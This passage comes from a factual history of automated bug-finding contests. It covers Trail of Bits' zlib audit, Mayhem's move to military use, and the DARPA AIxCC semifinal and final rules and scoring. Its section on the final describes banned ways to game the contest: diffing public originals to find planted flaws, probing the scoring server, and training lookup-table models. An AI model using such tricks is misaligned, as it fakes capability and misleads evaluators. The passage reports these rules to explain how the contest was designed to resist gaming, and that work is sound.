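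Cyberdyne found no memory flaws in zlib. The audit's five findings came from human review, the clang compiler and a tool made by TrustInSoft, a software verification company. The tool interprets a C program statement by statement and reports any operation whose result the C language leaves undefined. It ran tens of thousands of times slower than compiled code, so the auditors could give it only a few inputs. They extracted these from Cyberdyne's inputs, choosing a minimal set that still ran every statement Cyberdyne had reached. According to TrustInSoft's *Auditing zlib* (2016), zlib's co-author Mark Adler fixed the problems.

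None of the five findings caused faulty behavior with the compilers of the time. The auditors worried that future compilers, which may assume that undefined operations never happen, would turn the same source into a faulty program. They rated one finding, a function that different files declared with incompatible types, as medium severity and the other four as low.

In *CVE Request* (2016), MITRE, which runs the CVE catalog of publicly known vulnerabilities, assigned a total of four catalog numbers to three of the low-rated findings. It gave none to the medium-rated finding because it preferred to leave unexploitable code-quality problems out of the catalog. Goodman and Dinaburg wrote in 2018 that nobody had reported a vulnerability in the tested version of zlib, overlooking the catalog entries from their company's own audit.

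The auditors had expected Cyberdyne to find nothing, since people had examined zlib for years and it ran on almost every connected device. But a weak tool would also have found nothing. In the CGC, the organizers knew of at least one flaw in every program, so a system that found nothing had missed something. The auditors had no known flaws in zlib to check against, so they relied on coverage, the share of lines that ran during testing.

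| zlib file | Purpose | Lines run by Cyberdyne | Lines run by zlib's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| trees.c | Encodes compressed output | 93.6% | Almost none |
| deflate.c | Compresses data | 44.0% | Almost none |
| inftrees.c | Builds tables for decompression | 98.3% | 100% |
| inflate.c | Decompresses data | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| infback.c | Decompresses data by an alternative method | 0% | 100% |

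Dinaburg and Cuoq thought these figures compared very favorably with those for zlib's handwritten tests. They do for compression, which the handwritten tests barely covered, but the handwritten tests covered more of the decompression code.

The auditors concluded from the coverage and the lack of crashes that the code they had assessed was "highly unlikely" to contain memory flaws. A serious one was later found in zlib's compression code. It affected versions 1.2.2.2 through 1.2.11, according to Arch Linux's *CVE-2018-25032 log* (2022), so it was present in version 1.2.8, which Cyberdyne had tested. According to Ducklin's *Zlib data compressor fixes 17-year-old security bug*, Danilo Ramos reported the flaw in 2018 and zlib's developers wrote a patch that April. They did not release it until March 2022, after the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy had found the flaw again.

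Cyberdyne probably could not have found this flaw with the harnesses it had. The known ways to trigger it required either a special encoding option or an unusually low memory setting. Biggers (2022) calculated in *zlib memory corruption on deflate (i.e. compress)* that compressed items had to average more than 24 bits each to cause the overflow, and at the default memory setting he could not get the average much above 23. The audit's harnesses used the default settings, so more computing time would not have helped, but an engineer who varied the settings might have exposed the flaw. Coverage measurements would not have shown the gap, because a line counts as covered whatever settings it ran with.

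A human audit of a newer version of zlib produced similar evidence about untested functions. Aranguren, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Pentest Report*, spent 32 working days on zlib and found five vulnerabilities. The most serious was an overflow in gzprintf, a function that writes formatted text to a compressed file. It affected only builds for old systems without a length-checking function. Another vulnerability leaked memory contents through inflateCopy. Trail of Bits had not written harnesses for either function. The gzprintf flaw was probably present in 2016, since Aranguren and colleagues trace it to a cause first reported in 2003.

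Trail of Bits claimed that Cyberdyne had audited more code than a human could, faster, in greater detail and at a lower cost. The discount supports the claim about cost, though the company itself supplied the figure. Nobody audited the same version by hand for comparison, so little evidence supports the claim about detail.

### Mayhem becomes a product

Mayhem, the winner of the CGC, had an advantage over Cyberdyne at the start because it had run on Linux programs before the contest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the original tool, ran it for 15 minutes each on programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and reported 1,200 crashes. That figure comes from a company account, ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, whose author read about the crashes before joining the firm. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley,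 2018) describes a study of 37,391 Debian programs in which Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 attacks that opened a command shell. Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon and a co-founder of ForAllSecure.

Not all of Mayhem's later success on real software can therefore count as transfer from the CGC, but the contest did pay for improvements. ForAllSecure spent thousands of hours over two years extending the system, especially its symbolic executor. The team also learned to stop looking for a single best technique. Fuzzing made the final discovery of 67 percent of the bugs Mayhem found in the contest, and symbolic execution of the other 33 percent, but Brumley says the symbolic executor had often reached the promising code first and passed it to the fuzzer.

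The best public evidence of Mayhem's abilities after the contest is a test on objdump, a program that displays the contents of compiled files. A ForAllSecure engineer chose it because other people had already fuzzed its main library heavily and new bug reports had slowed. In about 60 hours on one workstation, Mayhem found flaws that received 12 CVE numbers. Three corrupted memory, eight could disclose memory contents and one only crashed the program. The account comes from the company, but the library's maintainer accepted the reports and supplied patches, and the CVE entries are public. The engineer credited the combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution, but the published test has no run with fuzzing alone, so it doesn't show how much the combination added.

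The US military became ForAllSecure's first major market. In 2017 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, began a project called VOLTRON to find and fix flaws in weapon systems automatically, Inside Defense reported. In April 2020 the unit gave ForAllSecure a five-year contract. C4ISRNET (2020) put the award at $45 million and listed Air Force, Navy and Army organizations that were using Mayhem. ForAllSecure's announcement, *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, calls $45 million the contract's ceiling, so the department may have paid less.

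ForAllSecure spent several years working with these users to turn the contest system into a product. Brumley called version 0.4 "terrible" in more than one respect, and many partners gave feedback on dozens of versions before the company reached version 1.4. Military customers wanted to run Mayhem on their own secure networks, while businesses often wanted it on commercial cloud services. ForAllSecure estimated that supporting both added about 20 percent to the work. By the time of the announcement, Mayhem could test Linux programs compiled from languages including C, C++, Go and Rust.

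ForAllSecure did not carry all of Mayhem's contest abilities into the product. It lists three of those abilities: finding flaws, patching them, and deciding when to patch. Its military partners advised it to concentrate on finding flaws. The company held back automatic patching but kept the testing tools that had checked patches during the contest, and customers could use them to see whether a new version of their software had broken something. The announcement does not mention the automatic attacks Mayhem built for the CGC. ForAllSecure does promise that Mayhem proves the vulnerabilities it reports, but a crashing input could be enough proof.

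The company held back automatic patching because lawyers told it that customers who let Mayhem alter a vendor's program might violate their license or lose their right to support, even if the patch worked well. This problem could not arise in the CGC because the rules let every system replace any program on its server.

The military had apparently wanted patches. In a CyberScoop article on what VOLTRON would do, Brumley said the Defense Department was interested in Mayhem largely for its "self-healing" abilities. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalog entry for the product, *ForAllSecure — Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)*, still has "remediation" in its title.

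Independent evidence of how well Mayhem worked for these customers is scarce. The Defense Innovation Unit, which sponsored VOLTRON, claimed that the project's tools had found unknown flaws in aircraft software within minutes. ForAllSecure's *How Mayhem Revolutionized U.S. Department of Defense Weapon Systems Security* claims more than a dozen users within the department. Outside the military, Simonite interviewed David Haynes, a security engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, for *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon*. Haynes had tested Mayhem on software that resizes images, and Mayhem had generated an image of meaningless gray and black pixels. He would not share the image because he considered it a security risk, which implies that it triggered a real flaw.

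### Research tools and human help

Shellphish's Mechanical Phish influenced research mainly through angr, the team's framework for analyzing binaries, which made up about 70,000 of the system's 100,000 lines of code. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues explain that university researchers normally write software that works just well enough to test an idea, and that little of it is usable afterward. Mechanical Phish had to run for ten hours with nobody to restart it, so the team adopted better engineering practices, such as automatically testing each change. They credit the contest with an "extreme improvement" in angr's reliability and speed, and report that their own lab, other labs and companies used the improved version in many later projects, which they do not name.

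The same work also produced two more specialized tools, Driller and Ramblr. Driller ran a fuzzer first, then followed each of the fuzzer's inputs symbolically to look for branches the fuzzer had not entered. This kept the number of paths manageable. Ramblr, the patching tool, later rewrote other binaries, many from hacking contests, though none were very large.

Other teams also made parts of their systems public. Carnegie Mellon released its platform for analyzing binaries, and Trail of Bits published the code of its fuzzer and symbolic executor. CodeJitsu had used AFLFast, whose code is also public. AFLFast is a modified version of the fuzzer AFL with a new way of choosing which inputs to mutate next.

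Shellphish found its next research question at the human hacking contest that followed the CGC final at DEF CON. The organizers had copied the CGC's format so that Mayhem, the winning machine, could play against people. Mayhem competed alone and came last of 15 teams, about 2 percent behind the team above it, though Brumley notes that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Shellphish had also qualified with a human team, so it had Mechanical Phish record what team members typed into each program and use that as starting inputs.

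By building on these human inputs, Mechanical Phish found more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team discovered. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues concluded that a machine could direct the analysis and give people small tasks where it got stuck, reversing the usual arrangement. The contest had not explored this possibility because it banned human help. Team member Ruoyu Wang later worked on bug-finding software that relies on human help, according to Fulton Schools' *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*.

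### The challenge programs as a benchmark

While Trail of Bits was moving Linux programs into DECREE to audit them, it was also porting the CGC's challenge programs to Linux and macOS so that other researchers could use them without installing a little-used operating system. Two interns did the porting. They replaced DECREE's seven system calls with Linux and macOS equivalents and made small changes so that ordinary compilers would accept the code. Trail of Bits also adapted the functional tests and proofs of vulnerability to run on one machine without a network. A few programs would not build and went into a separate folder.

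The company hoped the collection would help security tools improve, as shared test problems had helped machine learning. Researchers could measure how many flaws each tool found per hour or per unit of memory, and see which kinds it missed. They could compare the CGC systems with existing tools. They could also compare tools that read source code with tools that run binaries, which was impossible in DARPA's contest because it supplied no source code. Comparing a general defense with each program's human-made repair would show how much protection the defense gave and how much it slowed the program.

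Trail of Bits compared the challenge programs with three older test collections, including the National Security Agency's Juliet. It argued that the older collections tested tools on snippets of flawed code, whereas the challenge set had complete games, image processors and content management systems, in which a tool had to find a few flaws among much sound code. Another option was to add flaws to open-source projects, but then nobody would know how many other flaws those projects contained.

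On August 1, 2016, three days before the CGC final, the company wrote that it had "very high confidence" that people had found all the bugs in its own collection. Competitors in the final broke six challenge sets through flaws their authors had not known about. Those programs were new and the company's claim covered earlier ones, but the authors had prepared both in much the same way. A researcher who scores tools only against the listed flaws may therefore give no credit for a real discovery.

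Publishing the programs with their repairs and proofs also weakened them as a test, because developers can tune a tool to the answers. Porting the programs can change results too, because a flaw's effect may depend on how the compiler arranges memory. An input that crashes the original on DECREE may do nothing to a 64-bit version on Linux. Researchers need to confirm that each proof still works on the version they use before counting a missed flaw against a tool.

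### How real the challenge programs were

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expected the contest prototypes to "suffer" on truly real-world software. Goodman and Dinaburg took the opposite view of the contest programs, calling them "most certainly real" because they behaved in complex ways and contained vulnerabilities unknown to their authors.

The unknown flaws in the final support Goodman and Dinaburg's argument, since nobody had planted them. But the hard part of moving Cyberdyne to real software was getting the programs to run and deciding which functions and settings to test. A challenge binary was ready to run and took its input in one place, so the contest did not test whether a system could do either. Goodman and Dinaburg's own account of the zlib audit supports Shellphish on this point.

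Mayhem's record is the main evidence against Shellphish's pessimism about finding flaws. About a year after the final, it found a dozen flaws in a library that other fuzzers had already tested. But Mayhem had been finding crashes in Debian before the contest, so its record is weak evidence of how a system designed only for DECREE would have fared. The pessimism about patching has held up better. Ramblr's developers doubted it would work on large programs, and ForAllSecure left Mayhem's patcher out of its product, though it did so for legal reasons, so the patcher's technical quality remains untested.

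In 2018, Brumley hoped that anyone, not only a program's developers, would eventually be able to use systems like Mayhem to check software for flaws, though he set no date. This has partly happened at the Defense Department, which ForAllSecure says has used Mayhem to test critical software "both with and without developer participation". For open-source projects, Goodman and Dinaburg pointed in 2018 to Google's OSS-Fuzz, which already provided the kind of continuous testing they wanted Cyberdyne to offer.

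ForAllSecure later renamed itself Mayhem Security, and the security company Bugcrowd bought it in November 2025. Mayhem Security had 11 employees and had raised at least $36 million, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*. Bugcrowd mainly organizes human hackers to look for flaws in its customers' software, and it presented the purchase as a way to combine their work with Mayhem's automation.

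## The Linux kernel and four other projects in the AIxCC semifinal

Much as Trail of Bits had prepared zlib, the AIxCC organizers prepared five real projects for the August 2024 semifinal: the Linux kernel, Jenkins, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), the organizers also replaced each project's history with one large initial commit (a recorded set of changes to the code), followed by commits they had written or adapted themselves. Only flaws from the later commits counted, and each of these commits contained at most one planted flaw. The histories had fewer than 100 commits, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). The systems therefore had to handle the size, build process and input formats of a real project, but only had to search a short list of recent changes.

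Fewer than a third of the planted flaws could be copies of known ones. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* mentions a planted flaw in Jenkins, a back door that let an attacker run operating-system commands when specific conditions were met. Team Atlanta's members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, and some had worked on Crspy in the CGC.

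### The example flaw in the kernel

DARPA's first example task was the 2021 Linux kernel overflow CVE-2021-43267, which affects TIPC, a protocol that lets the computers in a cluster exchange messages. DARPA previewed the task in *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023) and presented it again at the competition's kickoff in March 2024.

One of these messages delivers an encryption key and contains two lengths, one for the message and one for the key. The kernel reserved memory based on the message length but copied the number of bytes given by the key length, without checking that the two were consistent. If the message length was set to 100 bytes and the key length to 1,000, the kernel would write far past the end of the reserved memory. The 2021 fix added the missing checks.

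DARPA chose Linux because so much depends on it. The request for comments cites Linux's use in over 81 percent of websites and 90 percent of public cloud workloads, as well as in medical equipment, autonomous vehicles and spacecraft. The flaw already had a public patch, a working attack and a detailed analysis, which probably made it a convenient worked example.

It also illustrated a weakness of existing tools. A researcher had found the flaw with CodeQL, which searches source code for patterns a user specifies. The query returned 60 candidates, and someone had to work out which were real. DARPA wanted competitors to improve such tools so they needed less manual checking. According to Team Atlanta, the researcher had been looking for a different mistake, in which arithmetic on a 16-bit size wraps around.

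Team Atlanta expected AIxCC to reward this kind of code reading and spent the first months building language-model tools for it. The team then learned that a proof of vulnerability had to be an input that triggered the flaw. Producing such an input is much harder than spotting suspicious code. Team Atlanta thought the rule discouraged using language models to find flaws, and turned to fuzzing.

### Why a kernel is hard to score

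While the operating system can report an ordinary program's crash, a kernel crash can stop the whole machine, including the software that was supposed to record the result. Testers therefore usually run the kernel in a virtual machine, which they have to boot before testing and may have to restart after a crash. The kernel also keeps running between tests, so one input can change how it responds to the next. DECREE had avoided this problem by starting the program afresh for each connection.

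All of this takes longer on larger projects. Team Atlanta put the kernel at 20 million lines of code and Tika at about 200,000, and asked DARPA to allow more time for larger projects in the final. Building, booting and bisecting took up much of the time on the kernel. Bisecting finds the commit that introduced a flaw. The system tests a version from the middle of the history, discards the half that cannot contain that commit, and repeats. A history of 100 commits takes about seven tests, and each test of the kernel can require another build and boot.

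The input is also more complicated, because it is a sequence of system calls rather than a file. Linux has over 400 system calls by Team Atlanta's count, and the order in which a program makes them matters. To trigger the TIPC flaw, for example, a program has to set up the protocol before it sends the malformed key.

The example came without a harness at first, and Team Atlanta assumed that its system would have to write complete programs that made the right system calls. In April 2024 the organizers released a harness that removed most of this work by reading a block of bytes as a list of commands. The first four bytes gave the number of commands, and each command sent either a network packet or a netlink message, which programs use to configure networking in the kernel. A sequence of system calls could then be supplied as a single test input, like those used for a file parser. This made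 the kernel easier to score, but the competition excluded the parts of the kernel that the harness could not reach.

### Google's two ways to fuzz it

Google helped the organizers design the challenges and built its own trial system for the kernel example. In June 2024 it described two options for fuzzing the kernel.

The first was Syzkaller, a fuzzer that generates sequences of system calls and had already found many flaws in Linux. Google rejected it because it explores the whole kernel, while the AIxCC harness exercised only specific parts.

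The second was AFL, a fuzzer normally used on ordinary programs. Google's engineers compiled the kernel with KCOV, which records the code each input reaches, and KASAN, which detects memory errors in the kernel. They ran this kernel in the QEMU emulator and wrote a wrapper around the harness. For each input from AFL, the wrapper ran the harness, passed the coverage record back to AFL, and searched the kernel's log for a KASAN report.

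The harness opened files or connections without closing them, so after many runs it would reach the system's limit and further fuzzing would be useless. Google changed the wrapper to close them after each input.

AFL could then fuzz the kernel, but even after hours it could not easily find the example flaw unless it started from inputs close to one that triggered it. Systems in the semifinal had only four hours per project. Google suggested having a language model read the harness and write better starting inputs.

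### The sandbox

DARPA ran every system in the same restricted environment.

| Resource | Limit in the semifinal |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 hours per project |
| Language models | $100 per project, spent on commercial models that DARPA had approved |
| Custom-trained models | Not allowed |
| Computers | Three machines, each with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory |
| Internet access | None |

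DARPA cut off the competing systems' internet access to keep the competition fair and reliable and to give attackers fewer ways in. It banned custom models because it wanted to learn what general-purpose models could do for security. The restrictions made the results easier to compare, but a developer using one of these systems would face few of them.

DARPA had told the teams that the kernel and Jenkins would appear, but not SQLite or Tika. During development, Team Atlanta also had to adapt its system to a different harness format for each example until June, when the organizers settled on standard fuzzing harnesses for C and Java programs but kept a separate format for the kernel.

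### What counted as a find or a fix

A system that reported a flaw had to submit an input that triggered it, name the sanitizer that would catch it, and identify the commit that introduced it. Team Atlanta had prepared to name the type of flaw instead of the commit, using the same public catalog of weaknesses as the CGC. But the TIPC flaw could fit several types, since it could count as a heap overflow, an out-of-bounds write or a failure to validate input. A planted flaw has only one correct commit, so a program can grade the answer.

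The edited history also allowed a crude method of repair. Google pointed out that a system could revert the commit that introduced the vulnerability, then restore pieces of it until the functional tests passed again. This requires no understanding of the code, and Google expected it to fail on more complicated repairs.

For Java, the organizers also had to decide what behavior counted as a flaw. Part of Jenkins's purpose is to run commands for its users, so a command running on the server may be a feature or an attack. DARPA based its Java checks on Jazzer's standard sanitizers. Team Atlanta had been working on web flaws such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser, but stopped when it learned which sanitizers DARPA would use.

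To submit a patch, a system needed an identifier that the scoring server issued only after accepting that system's proof of the flaw. A system that was good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them therefore had little chance to show its skill at repair. Zhang and colleagues list this among the lessons that led the organizers to change the rules for the final.

The server reported whether a patch applied and the project still compiled, but not whether the flaw was gone. Organizers also ran tests hidden from the systems. One of Team Atlanta's patches stopped the crash and passed all the public tests but failed the hidden ones.

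DARPA had hoped to measure whether maintainers would accept a patch. In its request for comments, it acknowledged that no widely accepted measure existed and proposed a 5 percent bonus for patches that passed automatic style checks. The organizers dropped the bonus before the semifinal. They also dropped partial credit for patches that broke one or two features, so a patch had to pass every functional test to score.

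### The scoring formula

The semifinal score had three parts:

score = diversity × accuracy × [α log₁₀(1 + D/α) + βP]

D is the number of flaws the system proved, P is the number it patched, and α and β are constants that DARPA set. Because of the logarithm, each additional discovery adds less than the one before, while every patch adds the same amount. In DARPA's example of a hypothetical competition worth 50 points, a system that found every flaw but patched none could earn at most 16.6 points, less than a system that found and patched a quarter of them. Finding flaws without patching them still earned points, unlike in the CGC qualifier.

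The diversity multiplier rewarded systems for handling different types of flaw:

diversity = 1 + log(1 + d) / [2 log(1 + n)] + log(1 + p) / [2 log(1 + n)]

Here n is the number of flaw types in the competition, d is the number of types the system found, and p is the number it patched. With seven types, a system that found three and patched one would have a multiplier of 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.5. The maximum was 2.

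The accuracy multiplier started at 1 and fell as a system made wrong or duplicate submissions. DARPA included it to stop systems from guessing repeatedly and using the scoring server's replies to find the flaws.

### Results

Trail of Bits (2024) counts 39 teams in the semifinal and Zhang and colleagues count 42, while DARPA says it received "nearly 40" systems. Together the teams found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, of which 11 were in C projects and four in Java. According to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a presentation by program manager Carney, the organizers had planted 59 flaws, so the teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Patches took two hours on average, half the time available for a project.

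These combined totals count a flaw as found if any system found it, so no single system can have done better. To reach the final, a system only had to find more than one flaw, across more than one type, according to DARPA's results page.

Some systems scored nothing on a project for reasons unrelated to finding flaws. lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, writes that his team's system failed completely on one or two of the five projects because of build errors the team had not tested for. This difficulty was realistic, since real projects all build differently, but the 37 percent therefore partly reflects how well the systems handled unfamiliar build scripts.

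The kernel contributed very little to the totals. DARPA announced that systems had found flaws in all five projects and patched flaws in four. Wheeler (2024) told a security mailing list that, according to DARPA's chart of the results, the systems had found and fixed many of the flaws in Nginx and a few in all but one of the other projects, and had struggled with the kernel. The kernel was therefore almost certainly the project without a patch.

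Accounts of what the systems found in the kernel conflict. About a week after the event, Team Atlanta wrote that no system seemed to have worked properly on it. lkmidas writes that his team was the only one to find a kernel flaw. His account fits DARPA's statement about all five projects, and the organizers had verified the results, so Team Atlanta was probably wrong about discovery. The kernel therefore accounts for at least one of the 22 discoveries and probably none of the 15 patches.

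Team Atlanta put most of its engineering work into the kernel, and its system found and correctly patched the example flaw. That flaw's patch and attack code had been public for years, so success on it was weak evidence that the system could handle an unfamiliar flaw. The team that did find a kernel flaw in the semifinal included Syzkaller, the fuzzer Google rejected, alongside AFL. It also analyzed the kernel harnesses to work out the structure of their input, though lkmidas does not say which method found the flaw.

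### A real flaw in SQLite

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also found a flaw that nobody had planted in FTS5, SQLite's text-search module. Users can give FTS5 options in pairs, such as "case_sensitive" followed by 1. The code read a value after each option name without checking that there was one. If a user supplied only the name, the code read one place past the end of the list, got a null pointer, and crashed when it tried to read from that address.

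Atlantis took about 15 minutes to build, write and test a patch that checked for the missing value and returned an error. The organizers reported the flaw to SQLite's developers on August 6 in a forum post, AIxCC Reporting's *Crash in FTS5 Module* (2024), and the developers wrote their own fix the same day. They first changed three functions, then undid two of the changes because those functions already had the necessary check, and rewrote the third. Several different patches can repair the same flaw, so a referee cannot grade a patch by comparing it with the official one.

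The find apparently earned no points. Under DARPA's rules, real flaws were supposed to count as much as planted ones, but Team Atlanta says previously unknown flaws did not count. The edited histories may explain the contradiction. Only flaws introduced after the first commit were in scope, and a flaw already in the current version of SQLite had probably entered with that commit.

Team Atlanta admits that human researchers might consider the flaw trivial, but Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2024), says the discovery inspired it to test its own AI agent on SQLite. The agent found a more serious memory flaw, which SQLite's developers fixed before it reached an official release.

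### From many languages to two, and no kernel

In their request for comments, the AIxCC organizers promised to reward systems that could handle "a variety of programming languages" and gave PHP, a language for websites, as an example. Team Atlanta prepared for more than ten languages. But by April 2024 the organizers had limited the semifinal to flaws in C and Java. They planned to use up to seven projects and eventually used five. DARPA kept the same two languages for the final but scored no tasks based on the Linux kernel.

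lkmidas attributes the first reduction to many considerations and rounds of feedback. Zhang and colleagues give a more specific reason for the changes after the semifinal: preparing each project had taken significant engineering effort, so the organizers adopted the OSS-Fuzz format for the final. The semifinal had borrowed from OSS-Fuzz's design but modified it for each project. Using the format directly meant that much of the work of building projects and writing harnesses was already done.

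This probably also explains why the kernel was removed, though Zhang and colleagues do not say so. Google had found the ordinary C and Java tasks easy to fuzz because they used the same interface as OSS-Fuzz, while the kernel needed an emulator and a custom wrapper. If the kernel had stayed, the organizers and every team would still have had to treat it as a special case. The poor results may have been another reason to remove it, since a task that almost no system can solve does little to show which systems are better.

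After the semifinal, Team Atlanta asked for a broader competition that would include Python, Rust and JavaScript, as well as tasks that mixed languages, such as kernel drivers written in Rust. It argued that these would test the competing systems on the kinds of code where people most needed them.

The organizers chose less varied software for the final but many more projects, with 24 having scored tasks, compared with five in the semifinal. They included one operating-system kernel, FreeRTOS, a small system for embedded devices, but supplied no harness for it and left it unscored. The team that had found the semifinal's kernel flaw moved its kernel specialists to other work. It later returned to Linux outside the competition and found twelve flaws in the kernel and related components, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

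## How the AIxCC final made real repositories scorable

The organizers chose only projects that worked with OSS-Fuzz, which let them use the same programs to build and run every task and to check what the competing systems submitted.

### From a public project to a task

The organizers began with a list of open-source projects that mattered to critical infrastructure or healthcare. According to Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, the organizers worked with Google's OSS-Fuzz team to add projects that OSS-Fuzz did not yet support. The scored tasks came from 14 C projects and 10 Java projects. The projects ranged from about 16,000 lines of code (libexif, which reads the information that cameras store in photos) to 4.9 million (the network analyzer Wireshark).

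The organizers copied each project's code as it stood on a chosen date. For most tasks, that date fell between December 2024 and June 2025. Their copy of jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, includes changes from June 30, 2025, four days after the scored round opened. At the other extreme, the task based on the logging library Log4j used code from July 2013.

The competition ran this code using OSS-Fuzz, which has build instructions, sanitizer settings, and one or more harnesses for each project. The scored projects had 301 harnesses in total, with between one and 55 per project. A harness makes a large project behave much like a challenge binary, so the organizers got some of DECREE's advantages from testing tools that developers already used.

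The organizers then planted flaws in most of the tasks by adding them to existing source code, as *AIxCC curl details* (2025) describes for the file-transfer program curl. They also prepared inputs that triggered the flaws, patches that removed them, and functional tests. These tests could include a project's public tests and others written for the competition, and the organizers did not always give competing systems a way to run them.

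Zhang and colleagues count 63 of these flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were written by hand and modeled on older flaws, so that a language model could not recall them from its training data. A few were real flaws that the organizers had found while preparing the tasks, or that OSS-Fuzz had found but nobody had reported. DARPA calls all 63 synthetic, so its count of planted flaws apparently includes these real ones.

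Unlike in the CGC, the AIxCC projects were public, so anyone with the original code could compare it with the organizers' version to locate the planted flaws. DARPA kept the choice of projects secret until the round and restricted internet access, but a team could have stored copies of likely projects in advance. DARPA therefore banned such comparisons, along with attempts to recognize the organizers' coding style and models trained to work as lookup tables of known flaws. It enforced these rules through audits and the threat of disqualification.

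DARPA let teams use some prior knowledge, whereas it had tried to exclude all of it with DECREE's unfamiliar protocols. Five of the seven teams brought collections of test inputs gathered from public sources, as security engineers can in ordinary work. lkmidas writes that his team sorted inputs from past vulnerabilities by file type, so that a system facing an unfamiliar image library, for example, could start with images that had exposed vulnerabilities in other software.

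### Sending out the tasks

The competition ran through GitHub, a site where many open-source projects store their code and review changes. When the organizers marked a new release of a project, GitHub notified the competition server, which sent the systems a full-scan task. When the organizers added a change through a pull request, GitHub's usual way of proposing changes, the server sent a delta-scan task. These events imitated the moments when a developer might want a security check, but they took place in the organizers' own copies of the projects.

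Each system received a deadline, an archive of the source code, and another archive with the OSS-Fuzz tools for building and running that code. For a delta scan, it also received a diff of the change. During the round, it could reach only the competition server, approved language models, and whatever it needed to build and run the harnesses. Up to eight tasks could be open at once, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

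In a full scan, a flaw anywhere in the code could score if a harness reached it, but in a delta scan the change had to have introduced or exposed the flaw. In DARPA's example, a change switches on a vulnerable feature that was off in the original code, and the flaw counts even though the faulty lines are old. The scoring server could check this by running the same input on the code before and after the change, since only the changed version should crash.

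The final had 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long. Changes without planted flaws ranged from 3,200 lines to more than a million, and gave the systems a chance to find real flaws in new code. Zhang and colleagues write that eight tasks had no planted flaws, but their detailed list shows twelve, five of them delta scans.

CSAW has since reused the format, including full and delta scans, in its Cyber Reasoning Challenge for university students. The contest runs on evaluation software from Team Atlanta, which won the AIxCC final.

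### Checking a proof

To prove a flaw, a system submitted an input that triggered it and named the harness and sanitizer that would reveal it. The competition server built the project with those settings and tried to reproduce the crash. The semifinal required the crash to come from a sanitizer, but in the final an input that made the program run out of memory or exceed a time limit could also count.

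The organizers also had to decide which crashes came from the same flaw. The overlong name from the buffer example could be 200 letters or 201, and a fuzzer might produce thousands of variants. The organizers grouped proofs partly by comparing their crashes and partly by running the proofs against patches prepared in advance. If one patch stopped two crashes, they probably had the same cause.

After the round, the organizers grouped the proofs from all teams. DARPA had no complete list of flaws in advance, because a system could find real flaws as well as planted ones, so it defined each vulnerability by the group of proofs that triggered it. This let AIxCC give credit for several flaws in the same program, which the CGC's scoring could not do.

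### The scoring formulas

A system could earn points by proving that a flaw existed, patching one, assessing a warning report, or submitting a bundle that linked a proof, a patch and a report on the same flaw. The warning reports used SARIF, a standard format for the results of tools that examine code without running it. Each report named a type of flaw and its location, and the system had to judge whether the flaw was real. Eight of the 13 reports sent during the final were correct.

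The score for each task was:

score = accuracy × (proofs + patches + assessments + bundles)

A team's total was the sum of its scores on all tasks. The first three kinds of submission lost value over time, according to the factor

t = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

which fell steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. For an assessment, the clock started when the report arrived.

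| Submission | Formula | Range of points if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2t | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 6t | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment of a warning report | t | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | 0.5 × (proof points + patch points) + b | Up to 7 |

The bundle formula counts proof and patch points only when the bundle contains both a proof and a patch. The term b adds 1 point for linking a warning report to a proof, 2 for linking it to a patch, and 3 for linking it to both. A bundle without a report can earn at most 4 points.

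A patch was worth three times as much as a proof because it solves the problem instead of only demonstrating it. A correct bundle saves a developer from having to work out which findings belong together, but a wrong one lost points because it wastes the developer's time.

Zhang and colleagues give the range for bundles as −7 to 7, but the lower figure does not fit DARPA's scoring guide. Under the guide, b drops to zero if any link in the bundle is wrong, so the maximum loss is 4. A system could lose that much only by pairing a good proof with a good patch for a different flaw.

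The accuracy multiplier depended on r, the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

| Share of accurate submissions | Multiplier | Reduction in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 6.25% |
| 40% | 0.8704 | 12.96% |
| 25% | 0.6836 | 31.64% |

A system could therefore be wrong half the time and lose little of its score. The organizers wanted to allow for experimental methods but discourage submitting guesses in bulk.

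When measuring accuracy, DARPA ignored patches that compiled but failed functional tests, because developers routinely revise a patch after an automatic test fails. It also ignored repeated proofs of the same flaw, which were useful for testing patches. But a second patch for a flaw the system had already repaired counted as inaccurate, as did a patch that repaired nothing.

If a system submitted several proofs of the same flaw, only the last earned points, so a late duplicate could reduce the value of an early discovery. Because one patch can repair several flaws, the organizers looked for the smallest set of patches that covered every flaw the system had repaired, and preferred narrow patches over broad ones. The team's other patches counted against its accuracy.

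lkmidas says these rules caused his team "a whole lot of headaches". It added two components to its system just to detect duplicate patches, testing each patch against the proofs for other suspected flaws. The final rulings on duplicates came after the third practice round, so the team had little time to test the new components. DARPA published the revised guide on June 6, 20 days before the scored round.

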